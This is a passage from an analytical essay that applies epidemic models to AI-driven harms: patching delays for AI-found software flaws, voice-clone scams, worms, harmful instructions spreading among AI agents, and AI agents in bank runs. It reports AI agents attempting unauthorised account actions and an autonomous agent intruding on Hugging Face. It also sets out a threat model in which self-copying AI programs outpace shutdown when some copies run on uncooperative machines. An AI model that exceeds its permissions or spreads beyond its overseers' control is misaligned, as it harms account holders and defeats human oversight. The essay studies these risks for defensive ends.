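The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones, and each search finds half of the remaining easy flaws and one in a thousand of the hard ones. The first search finds 60 flaws and the second about 35 more, so the formula estimates a total of about 144 when there are 10,100. Similarly, an epidemic slows early when people differ in susceptibility, because the most susceptible tend to be infected first.

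Overlap between independent searches is another clue to how many flaws exist. If two teams find 100 flaws each and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 in total. If only one is the same, there are probably about 10,000. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 on 8 September to about 1,670 on 2 November.

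The jump in duplicates would fit a shrinking pool of flaws, but there are more ordinary explanations. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the jump may reflect when somebody entered the duplicates. People who run similar tools also tend to find the same flaws, however many others remain. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, attributes the duplicates he has seen to several people running the same tools (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026).

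Curl is a useful test because people have audited its code for years. If depletion were well advanced anywhere, reports to curl should be slowing, but Stenberg said in October that they were not. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were below high severity, according to KIberblick, so curl's serious flaws may be running out even as reports continue.

The most encouraging sign comes from Linux. In November its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, passed on a colleague's claim that fixes in one part of the kernel were arriving faster than new reports of flaws. Torvalds added that most other parts had probably not reached that point. When fixes outpace reports, the backlog of known flaws shrinks, but there could still be as many undiscovered flaws as before.

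### A flaw is still open until somebody installs the patch

The model assumes that a flaw disappears when someone finds it. But a programmer has to confirm the flaw and write a patch, and the owner of every affected computer has to install it. Until then, a published flaw can be more dangerous than an undiscovered one because more attackers know about it.

The first delay is in writing patches. By 2 November, Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 had been fixed. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings since 8 September, but only 15 fixes. These figures, which VulnCheck calls damning, overstate the gap because the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). VulnCheck itself traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes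 in the ledger.

Many of the findings may not be security flaws. Of 34 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, the project rejected 19, confirmed 6 as minor and had yet to assess 9. Developers still have to read the false reports, which slows fixes for real flaws.

The second delay is in installing patches. The American telecoms company Verizon estimated in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that attackers were already known to be using. In 2025 it found that the median time to patch such flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network was 32 days, but firms had fully fixed only 54 percent of them over the year. These figures predate the surge, so they don't measure how firms are coping with ten times as many patches from Microsoft.

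Attackers are exploiting newly published flaws sooner. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 55 days, 22 percent are still unpatched after 120 days and 36 percent after 80. So even if patching has not slowed, over 50 percent more computers are now vulnerable when the first attack comes. This calculation is rough because some firms patch within hours and others never do.

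In the worst cases, attacks begin before almost anyone has had time to patch. In February, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw that an AI agent had found in its software for controlling who can access a company's systems. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days and five more within seven (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At the patching pace Verizon reported, 92 percent of computers would still have been unpatched after a week.

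The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. But owners have good reason to test a patch before installing it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies, which suggest that hurried patching is breaking things. Finding extra workers for such an emergency is a separate problem from whether the flaws run out.

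### Do fewer flaws mean fewer attacks?

Attackers use only a small fraction of published software flaws. They were already using three of the flaws in Microsoft's September release, and one each in October's and November's. Talos found that published flaws rose by 105 percent in a year while additions to CISA's list of known exploited flaws rose by 37 percent, which suggests that most of the flaws AI finds are of little use to attackers.

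Other counts show exploitation rising faster than that:

- VulnCheck has 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 and puts their share of all published flaws at a steady 1.4 percent. With a steady share, exploited flaws double when published ones do.
- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.
- Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports growth of almost 100 percent in exploitation, also from Google.

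The lists are based on different kinds of evidence. CISA adds a flaw only after it has proof of an attack, so its list lags behind events and will probably gain some of the autumn's flaws later. We can safely say that the great majority of newly published flaws go unused, but not that exploitation is growing much more slowly than discovery.

All of these lists count flaws rather than attacks, and attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations. According to Talos, more than a third of the flaws in active use date from 2025 or earlier. In early September 2026, researchers' decoy computers were still recording attempts to use flaws with catalogue numbers from 2017 to 2019. Attackers keep trying these flaws because some owners have never installed the patches, which have been available for years.

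An intruder also needs only one way in. Suppose companies have an average of 50 usable flaws each, scattered at random. Removing 90 percent of the flaws leaves an average of five, and more than 99 percent of companies still have at least one. Removing 90 percent of the remainder leaves an average of half a flaw, and 39 percent of companies still have at least one. Removing flaws would therefore hardly reduce the number of possible victims until nearly all the flaws were gone, though it would make each attack harder to prepare. In an epidemic, by contrast, every immune person slows the spread.

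### Does being hit protect anyone?

Losing money to a cloned voice may make a victim warier, but it can also make them a target again. The US Federal Trade Commission warns that swindlers buy and sell lists of people who have already lost money, and who may therefore pay again, then offer to recover the money for a fee. Repeat victims alone don't prove that one scam raises the risk of another, since they may have been easy to deceive all along. But there is little reason to expect a scam to leave anything like the lifelong immunity that follows measles. And because AI makes each attempt cost so little, swindlers can keep calling long after the easiest victims have become wary.

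A hacked firm that patches the flaw its attackers used gains protection only against attacks through that flaw. An intruder who has already stolen passwords or installed a hidden way back in can return after the patch, which is why CISA requires agencies to check for signs of a break-in as well as patch the most dangerous flaws. An attack by one group also doesn't keep others out, because all six groups that exploited the BeyondTrust flaw could use it against any customer who had not yet patched.

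### Do attackers adapt like a virus?

Attackers have mostly concentrated on computers that were never protected, whereas a new variant of a virus gets past existing immunity. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, thinks attackers are using fewer unknown flaws because AI is better at working out what a patch fixes than at finding flaws in software whose code is secret. Google's researchers suggest much the same. An attacker can use AI to identify a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, then attack anyone who has not updated. A patch therefore protects those who install it but makes everyone else easier to attack, whereas vaccinating one person does not make the neighbours easier to infect.

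A way around an incomplete patch would be more like an escaping variant, as would a new class of flaw in software that everyone had thought clean. Talos has seen no new class of flaw from AI so far, and Mozilla doubts that one is coming. A self-spreading program would be a harder case. If it relied on a single flaw, it would run out of unpatched computers, much as measles runs out of susceptible children. If it could find a second flaw, every computer with that flaw would be susceptible, including those patched against the first. Many people in Manaus may have become susceptible again in a similar way when the Gamma variant arrived. Swindlers can escape people's defenses even more easily, because someone who has learned to distrust a call from a grandson in jail may still believe one from the bank.

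## Would caution, seasons or isolation stop an AI-driven harm?

People could learn to avoid scams, even though scams may never run out of victims. Caution works against a disease when people see the harm soon, know how it reaches them and can stay away from it. AI impersonation meets the first two conditions poorly, because victims usually notice the harm only after they have paid, and some never learn that AI was involved. Whether caution works therefore depends largely on whether people can recognise a fake voice while listening to it.

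### Can people hear a cloned voice?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When both recordings were real and came from one person, the typical listener said yes every time. When one was a clone of the other speaker's voice, the typical listener said yes 83 percent of the time. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified clones 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

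*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners to compare recordings of public figures. The listeners took a clone for the real speaker only 59 percent of the time, but they also doubted real recordings, accepting two from the same person as a match only 69 percent of the time. In both experiments, a clone passed roughly 85 percent as often as the real person did.

Most of the listeners in *VIPBench* could not name the speaker, and a mother might do better with her son's voice. The little evidence on familiar voices isn't encouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that people were 60 to 80 percent accurate in many experiments, but that in one, people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37 percent of the time. However, few people know a professor's voice as well as their own child's.

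Scam calls also put pressure on the listener, which most experiments leave out. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts from bank, tax and lottery scams, read by people or by AI. Participants correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI 37.5 percent of the time. The study had 22 participants, two human speakers and two artificial voices, so the result could depend heavily on the particular voices. Its more useful finding is that listeners relied mostly on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI recordings also had.

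Practice helps people detect fake speech a little. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real or fake and learned the answer after each one. Accuracy was 67 percent in the first five rounds and 71 percent among people who had played more than 15 rounds, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

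### Synthetic video

People can spot most older fake videos, but the newest ones are much harder to spot. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed about 118 students clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience. The students recognised 70 to 75 percent of fakes from two older collections, but only 52.6 percent of those from seven recent video generators. They were right about real clips roughly three-quarters of the time in every collection. All the clips were muted and five seconds long, so the newer generators are the most likely reason for the drop.

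Students caught about three-quarters of the clips from two of the generators, but they called only 25 percent of the clips from the hardest one fake. They called real clips fake almost exactly as often, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. A live video call gives a suspicious person more to judge by, because it has sound, lasts longer and lets them ask questions.

People also don't seem to know when they are being fooled. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people recognised 72 percent of fake videos and 79 percent of real ones, and were equally confident about both.

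### The cost of being suspicious

Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake voices had barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. The two games used different sets of recordings and whoever chose to play, so the comparison is rough. (One of the two researchers also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice-cloning software.)

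More suspicion works differently from the behavioural feedback that slows an epidemic. Staying at home during an outbreak prevents infection even if people can't tell who is ill, but hanging up on suspicious calls only works if they correctly judge which calls are suspicious.

Suppose a thousand people get an urgent call that sounds like a relative, and ten of the voices are clones. At the accuracy in the 2026 game, they would spot seven of the clones and wrongly suspect about 355 of the 990 real relatives. With clones from commercial services, which players recognised only 61 percent of the time, they would spot six. People are less suspicious on the phone than in a game where half the clips are fake, so they would suspect fewer real relatives but also miss more clones. Few families would put up with hanging up on a third of genuine emergency calls, so this kind of caution would not last.

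### Are losses falling?

Scam losses in the United States have not leveled off, as we would expect if people were learning to avoid scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows reported losses from internet crime rising from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. More reporting can't explain much of this, because complaints rose by only about a quarter, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700.

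Victims linked $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, or about 4 percent. Of this, $632 million came from investment scams. Scams using cloned voices of relatives in distress, the best-known kind of AI scam, accounted for just over $5 million. The true share is probably higher because, according to the FBI, many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. That also makes it hard for them to warn others about it.

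Some scam losses have fallen elsewhere. Singapore's scam losses fell from S$1,112 million in 2024 to S$913 million in 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*), and the police's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* shows a further fall. In the United Kingdom, the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) recorded smaller losses to people posing as banks, police or other organisations, although total losses to payment scams rose.

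| Change in losses from a year earlier | All scams | Impersonating officials or organisations | Investment scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, victims aged 60 and over, 2025 | +59% | +99% (government only) | +92% |
| United Kingdom, payments that victims authorised, 2025 | +19% | −12% | +40% |
| Singapore, first half of 2026 | −18% | −32% (government only) | −5% |

The American row covers all internet crime, and none of these figures separates AI scams from the rest. But scammers can use much the same AI tools against people in all three countries, so losses do not have to rise as the tools improve.

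It is less clear that caution explains the falls. UK Finance (2025) credits education campaigns with part of the drop in impersonation losses, while the Singapore police list many measures against phone lines, websites and bank accounts. Some of the losses may also have shifted to other scams. Singapore's losses to fake officials fell by S$42 million in the first half of 2026, but losses to business email compromise, in which scammers pose as a supplier or an executive, rose by S$38 million. Those losses came from only 262 cases, so a few large thefts could account for most of the increase, and there is no evidence that the same criminals switched.

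### Precautions that don't depend on a good ear

Caution may work against fake-voice scams because people can protect themselves without recognising that a voice is fake. Someone who gets a call that seems to be from a daughter in trouble can hang up and ring her usual number. A company can require a second employee to confirm any new bank details by phone. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity, describes a family that agreed on code words after fake emergency calls reached older people they knew.

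A call-back rule also avoids the problem of false alarms. If people followed it for 80% of the thousand urgent calls, they would catch about eight of the ten clones, more than they would by listening. A genuine relative would lose only a minute or two. Because the rule is a routine, it can outlast the fear that prompted it, unlike most of the caution people showed during COVID-19 and mpox.

Institutions can do some of the checking too. Singapore's main retail banks now send a notice through their apps when they call a customer, so a call without a notice is suspect. The police there plan to test a single phone number prefix for their calls.

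The best evidence that such measures can reduce losses comes from the United Kingdom. Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom swindlers trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. This gave banks a reason to invest in stopping fraud. Losses then fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that the prospect of reimbursement had made customers significantly less cautious.

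This fall and UK Finance's 19 percent rise measure different things. The Payment Systems Regulator explains that the evaluation dates each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim and includes payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) warns that some fraud may have moved outside the rule's scope, in which case the 21 percent figure overstates the benefit.

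Delaying payments is another precaution that doesn't require skill at spotting scams, because a victim with a day to think may call the real relative. British banks were allowed to hold suspicious payments for longer starting in the same month as the reimbursement rule. Frontier Economics left that change out of its evaluation, so how much of the fall came from it is unknown.

Call-backs work only when the swindler is impersonating someone the victim can contact another way. A person who has spent three months chatting with a fake investment adviser has nobody else to ring, and investment scams make up 71 percent of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Call-backs could help against distress calls, business email compromise, government impersonation and fake technical support, which together make up about 7 percent of those losses but 29 percent of losses from internet crime overall.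 They could therefore still prevent a great deal of harm.

Scams may stay profitable even when people take effective precautions. A swindler keeps calling as long as the average takings per call exceed the cost of a call. Suppose each successful scam brings in $5,000. If a human caller costs $5 per call, the swindler needs one success in 1,000 calls to break even. If an AI call costs 10 cents, the swindler needs only one in 50,000. Precautions that cut the success rate from one in 500 to one in 5,000 would make human calls unprofitable, but AI calls would still bring in ten times what they cost. Victims' total losses would fall by 90 percent only if the number of calls stayed the same.

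### A season that attackers choose

Some attacks follow the calendar. Barrington and colleagues describe a call that thousands of voters got days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Scammers posing as tax officials are more believable near a filing deadline. In 2021 American agencies warned that ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files until it pays, tended to strike on holidays and weekends, when fewer staff are at work.

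Influenza recedes in summer because it spreads less easily then, and each broken chain of infection leaves fewer people to restart the epidemic. A scammer who stops posing as a tax official in May loses nothing, because he can pose as a delivery company instead and return to taxes next year. Defenders can use the calendar to plan extra staffing, but a seasonal drop in tax scams doesn't bring the harm closer to ending.

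### Three programs that spread by themselves

For a self-spreading program, isolation means disconnecting infected machines before they infect others. The faster the program spreads, the less time there is to do this.

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. Early on, the number doubled about every 37 minutes, so each infected machine was infecting about 1.1 others an hour. To bring Rt below 1, owners would have had to disconnect infected machines within 53 minutes on average, but most did not know their machines were infected.

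Under Fraser and colleagues' condition, perfect isolation works only if R0 is below 1/θ, where θ can stand here for the share of infected machines that nobody disconnects. While targets were plentiful, a machine left running for a week would have infected about 190 others, so isolation would have failed if owners overlooked more than about one infected machine in 190.

| | Code Red (2001) | Conficker (2008) | WannaCry (2017) |
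|---|---|---|---|
| Patch came out before the attack by | About a month | About a month | About two months |
| Machines infected | 359,000 in 14 hours | About 9 million by January 2009, on one estimate | More than 200,000 within days |
| What slowed it | A date in its own code, then patching | Patching, and cutting it off from its makers | An off switch in its own code |
| What remained | A second wave in August | Nearly a million infected machines six years later | Fresh outbreaks more than a year later |

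The Code Red worm stopped spreading on 20 July because its code limited spreading to the first 19 days of each month. It started again on 1 August. Researchers at CAIDA, an American internet measurement group, checked a sample of the infected machines. About a third had the patch before the restart, and about two-thirds had it soon after. Many owners, like people in an epidemic, acted only when the danger was visible. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but an unpatched machine could catch it again.

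Isolating the Conficker worm from its makers left many computers infected. Security companies and internet authorities took control of the web addresses it used to receive orders, and its makers eventually abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Infected computers often seemed to work normally, so their owners had little reason to fix them.

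WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment, so its victims could not miss it. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. On the day it appeared, the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in its code. The program checked for that address and shut down if it got an answer. Registering the address slowed the attack within hours, but only because the makers had included a check they could have left out. Unpatched computers remained susceptible, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC.

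### Why an infection can linger on a network

In the 1990s many computer viruses survived for months at very low levels, even though antivirus companies usually had a remedy within weeks. This was puzzling, because in the standard model an infection stays rare for long only if it spreads just fast enough to survive.

Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani offered an explanation in 2001. Let k be the number of connections a machine has, and let λ be the rate at which an infected machine infects each machine it is connected to, divided by the rate at which owners clean infected machines. If every machine has the same number of connections, the infection persists when λ is above 1/k. When machines differ, the threshold becomes:

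λ = (average of k) / (average of k²)

The square appears because well-connected machines are more likely to catch the infection and, once infected, pass it to more machines.

Suppose 99 percent of machines have 4 connections each and 1 percent have 400. The average of k is about 8 and the average of k² is about 1,616, so the threshold is 8/1,616, or about 0.005. If every machine had 8 connections, the threshold would be 0.125, about 25 times as high. In some mathematical networks, the average of k² grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold falls to zero and an infection can persist however poorly it spreads.

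Real networks are finite, though, and a persistent infection can be extremely rare. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied in most detail, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where m is half the average number of connections. With six connections on average and λ at 0.05, about one machine in 400 is infected. With λ at 0.02, the share falls to about one in nine million, so the infection would die out in a network of a million machines.

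The model also assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected at once, as with Code Red after a restart, but patching makes a machine permanently immune. And it assumes that the infection travels along fixed connections, such as the contacts in an email address book. Code Red and WannaCry mostly tried internet addresses at random, so a machine's number of contacts made little difference.

The same mathematics suggests that protecting a few highly connected machines could be an effective defence. In the example, protecting the 1 percent of machines with 400 connections raises the threshold from 0.005 to about 0.4, while protecting a random 1 percent hardly changes it. This works only if someone can identify those machines and get their owners to act.

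### Instructions that pass between AI agents

AI agents that work together send each other messages, so a harmful instruction can spread among them even if the computers they run on have no flaws. An agent that coordinates hundreds of others is much like a machine with 400 connections.

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. Harmful content in one agent's memory reached nearly all of them in about 30 rounds. They also worked out when it would fail to spread. In each pair, one agent asks and the other answers, and the content passes only from the asker. Let c be the share of agents that carry it, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when asking, and γ the chance that a carrier gets rid of it in a given round. Then in each round:

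c changes by βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The content dies out if the recovery rate, γ, is at least half the transmission rate, β. If β is 0.8, at least 40 percent of carriers have to recover in each round. If only 10 percent do, the content settles in 75 percent of the agents, like an endemic disease. The models in this simulation are now several generations old, so the speed of spread is a poor guide to current agents, but the condition for dying out doesn't depend on which model the agents use.

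Later research looked at ways to speed up recovery. *Cowpox* (2025) describes a remedy that spreads from agent to agent, curing carriers and protecting agents that the harmful content has not yet reached. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) tested simpler defences in simulated teams of agents, including false memories of having handled a bad instruction safely. These reduced the spread but also tended to reduce cooperation between agents. Quarantine has a similar drawback, since it keeps healthy people apart as well as infected ones.

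### Who can disconnect it

Isolation is easiest when one organisation runs every copy of a system. If a company's agents are passing on a harmful instruction, it can pause them all, clear their memories and restart them, which amounts to a recovery rate of 100 percent. The company still has to remove the instruction from any files or messages the agents will read again.

A company that runs an AI model can also cut off people who misuse it. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. It investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them, but the group had already got into a few of its targets. The victim of an attack can act too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had itself detected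 and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that July, largely with the help of its own AI.

None of this works on copies that run on other people's machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can't switch it off. A program that carried such a model would need powerful computers, which would limit how many machines it could infect. Those machines would be in many countries, and their owners might not know about the infection or might have started it.

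Suppose each copy of a program makes three more, and the authorities can immediately shut down every copy on a cooperating company's servers. If a quarter of the copies run elsewhere, each surviving copy produces an average of 0.75 more survivors, and the program dies out. If half run elsewhere, each survivor produces an average of 1.5 more, and the program keeps spreading however quickly the companies act.

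## Is there a lender of last resort for AI-driven harms?

When nobody can disconnect a harmful program, people can only hope that some institution will replace what they have lost. A central bank can do this in a panic because depositors want cash and it can create as much as they ask for. This also works when AI starts or speeds up a run, provided the money arrives in time. But when AI has caused a real loss, no institution can make stolen records secret again or repair broken systems on demand.

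### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-documented panic involving automated trading is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. That September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint timeline centred on the E-Mini, a contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whose price tracks 500 large American companies.

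| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment firm's program starts selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by more than 5 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

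The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of these contracts and sold them on to each other. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. Other buyers had withdrawn, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

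The pause gave buyers a moment to return without adding any money to the market. The firm's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising. Since the firm was still selling, other traders had probably become more willing to buy. But the price may already have been low enough to attract bargain hunters, so this one event can't show that it would have kept falling without the pause.

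The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept collapsing after the E-Mini began to recover, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, which they could do because a trade is an entry in a record. But when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, most of the firm's trades stood, and it survived only because investors put in $400 million.

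People still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash. The regulators' timeline begins with the large sale. The exchange replied that the sale was ordinary hedging and made up less than 9 percent of trading while it lasted. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. But he had switched off his program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, so he is unlikely to have been the main cause.

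Pauses can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall, and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. It reached the second within minutes of reopening, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped for the day. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Depositors who expect a bank to close have the same reason to withdraw their money quickly.

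### What AI agents do when a bank looks weak

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Newer agents can read the news and reason about what others will do. That might make them less likely to overreact, or it might lead them all to the same conclusion at once.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated banks whose depositors were language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Each bank had 15 depositors, all running the same model, and each depositor chose over 12 rounds whether to stay or withdraw. The bank was sound if they stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount when its cash ran out. The researchers ran the simulation five times with each of seven models, and 27 of the 35 banks failed. They then let depositors make binding promises to stay.

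| Arrangement | Banks that survived |
|---|---|
| No promises | 8 of 35 |
| The bank pays depositors who promise | 19 of 35 |
| The bank asks for unpaid promises | 25 of 35 |
| Depositors form their own coalition | 26 of 35 |

Paying for promises worked least well, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. Early promises seemed to matter most. Across the experiments, groups that committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for groups that committed at most 10 percent. That may be partly because calmer agents both promise early and stay. Coalitions also did little to help the two GPT models, whose banks survived only once in ten attempts.

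The researchers chose the bank's cash and assets so that it could either fail or survive, and it had no central bank to borrow from. The 77 percent failure rate is therefore not a forecast for real banks.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports calmer behavior from language models acting as investors who could pull their money out of a fund. The models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When it was neither strong nor hopeless, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so the outcome was hard to predict. These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues, who deliberately built banks in this uncertain middle range.

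Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error. These agents all withdrew, even from strong funds. Each time an agent stayed in and lost everything, it lowered its score for staying, and once it stopped staying, it could not learn that staying was usually profitable. Better information about the fund made no difference to these agents. The language models, however, acted alike when each was given its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. So a central bank's promise might calm one kind of AI but have no effect on another until those agents had experience of it.

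### Does it help if the agents differ?

If a thousand agents make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this fails when the agents think alike. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors and ρ the average correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the average error of N agents is then:

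(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. In their test of seven models on 64 trading decisions, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and models from different companies were not clearly more independent than models from the same one.

AI advisers may cause a crash through their safety rules rather than through shared opinions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated millions of clients whose AI advisers traded 20 stocks. When the advisers shared an opinion, they mostly moved money from one stock to another. The whole market fell when automatic safety rules made them all sell at once, for example after prices became more volatile. Spreading clients across more AI companies changed the worst falls by 0.2 percent.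 Combining three other measures reduced them by 63 percent: giving clients different safety rules, spreading sales over several days, and capping the advisers' share of trading.

In the same model, doubling the advisers' share of the market makes the worst declines about 40 percent larger. If advisers had managed a tenth of the market in 2020, that year's crash would have been almost 9 percentage points deeper. These figures depend on how strongly sales move prices in the model, and real advisers may follow different rules. But like the pause of 2010, the remedy slows selling without anyone having to put up money.

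### Can a central bank act within minutes?

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)). An agent that detects a better interest rate or a sign of trouble could move its owner's money at once. Large banks have already caught agents attempting unauthorised actions in customers' accounts, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

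Suppose a bank has cash for 20 percent of its deposits. The cash lasts ten hours if customers withdraw 2 percent of deposits an hour, but only ten minutes if their AI agents withdraw 2 percent a minute. A central bank that needs three hours to value the bank's collateral can lend in time only in the first case.

One answer is for the central bank to value banks' collateral before a crisis. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in 2016 that banks should pledge enough assets in advance to cover all their deposits and short-term debts. The central bank could then lend as fast as AI agents withdrew money, without having to judge collateral during the crisis, which was the hard part of Bagehot's rule even at human speed. But banks would have to hold more or safer assets for each dollar of deposits, which would make lending more expensive.

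The other option is to slow transfers. Unlike a virus, deposits can move only as fast as banks' software allows. A bank could limit how much an AI agent may transfer in an hour or ask the customer to confirm large transfers. Barr favours checking that the customer really consented. Limits that customers know in advance seem safer than ones a bank imposes during a run, because people who fear a halt may rush to get their money out first, as investors appear to have done when China's stock market introduced circuit breakers in 2016.

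The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it would test whether AI agents herd in ways that deepen a sell-off (Insurance Journal (2026)). It is also considering market-wide pauses and "kill switches" for faulty trading systems (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Members of an expert group it convenes worry that agents may act too fast for a kill switch, and that using one could stop a service people depend on (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)).

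### When something is really missing

Lending can still help after a cyberattack, because a real loss often leaves other people short of cash. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American insurers and doctors. Clinics went on treating patients but could not get paid. The company's owner lent them about $9 billion without interest, and the government's Medicare programme advanced more than $3 billion. Like a sound bank during a run, these clinics were solvent but short of cash, and the loans kept many of them open.

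The loans did not undo the attackers' theft of about 190 million people's records. After the company paid a $22 million ransom, a second gang claimed to have the data. A central bank can create money because money is a claim on the bank that people accept in payment. But a medical history is valuable to the patient partly because few people know it, and no payment can make it secret again once others have copied it.

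Other losses are easier to reverse. A bank that loses its account records can restore them from a copy, and since 2015 many American banks have kept daily copies in protected vaults under a scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Copies cost little and a bank can make as many as it likes, so they are about the closest equivalent to the cash a central bank lends in a panic. But the bank has to make them before the attack, whereas a central bank can create money after a run has begun.

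A bank whose computers have failed can suffer a run that lending can't stop. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* suggests that the next run may start with fraud or a payments outage rather than bad loans. If a bank's payment software is down, customers can't withdraw the money that the central bank lends it, and to them the bank looks much like one that has no money.

### Governments as insurers

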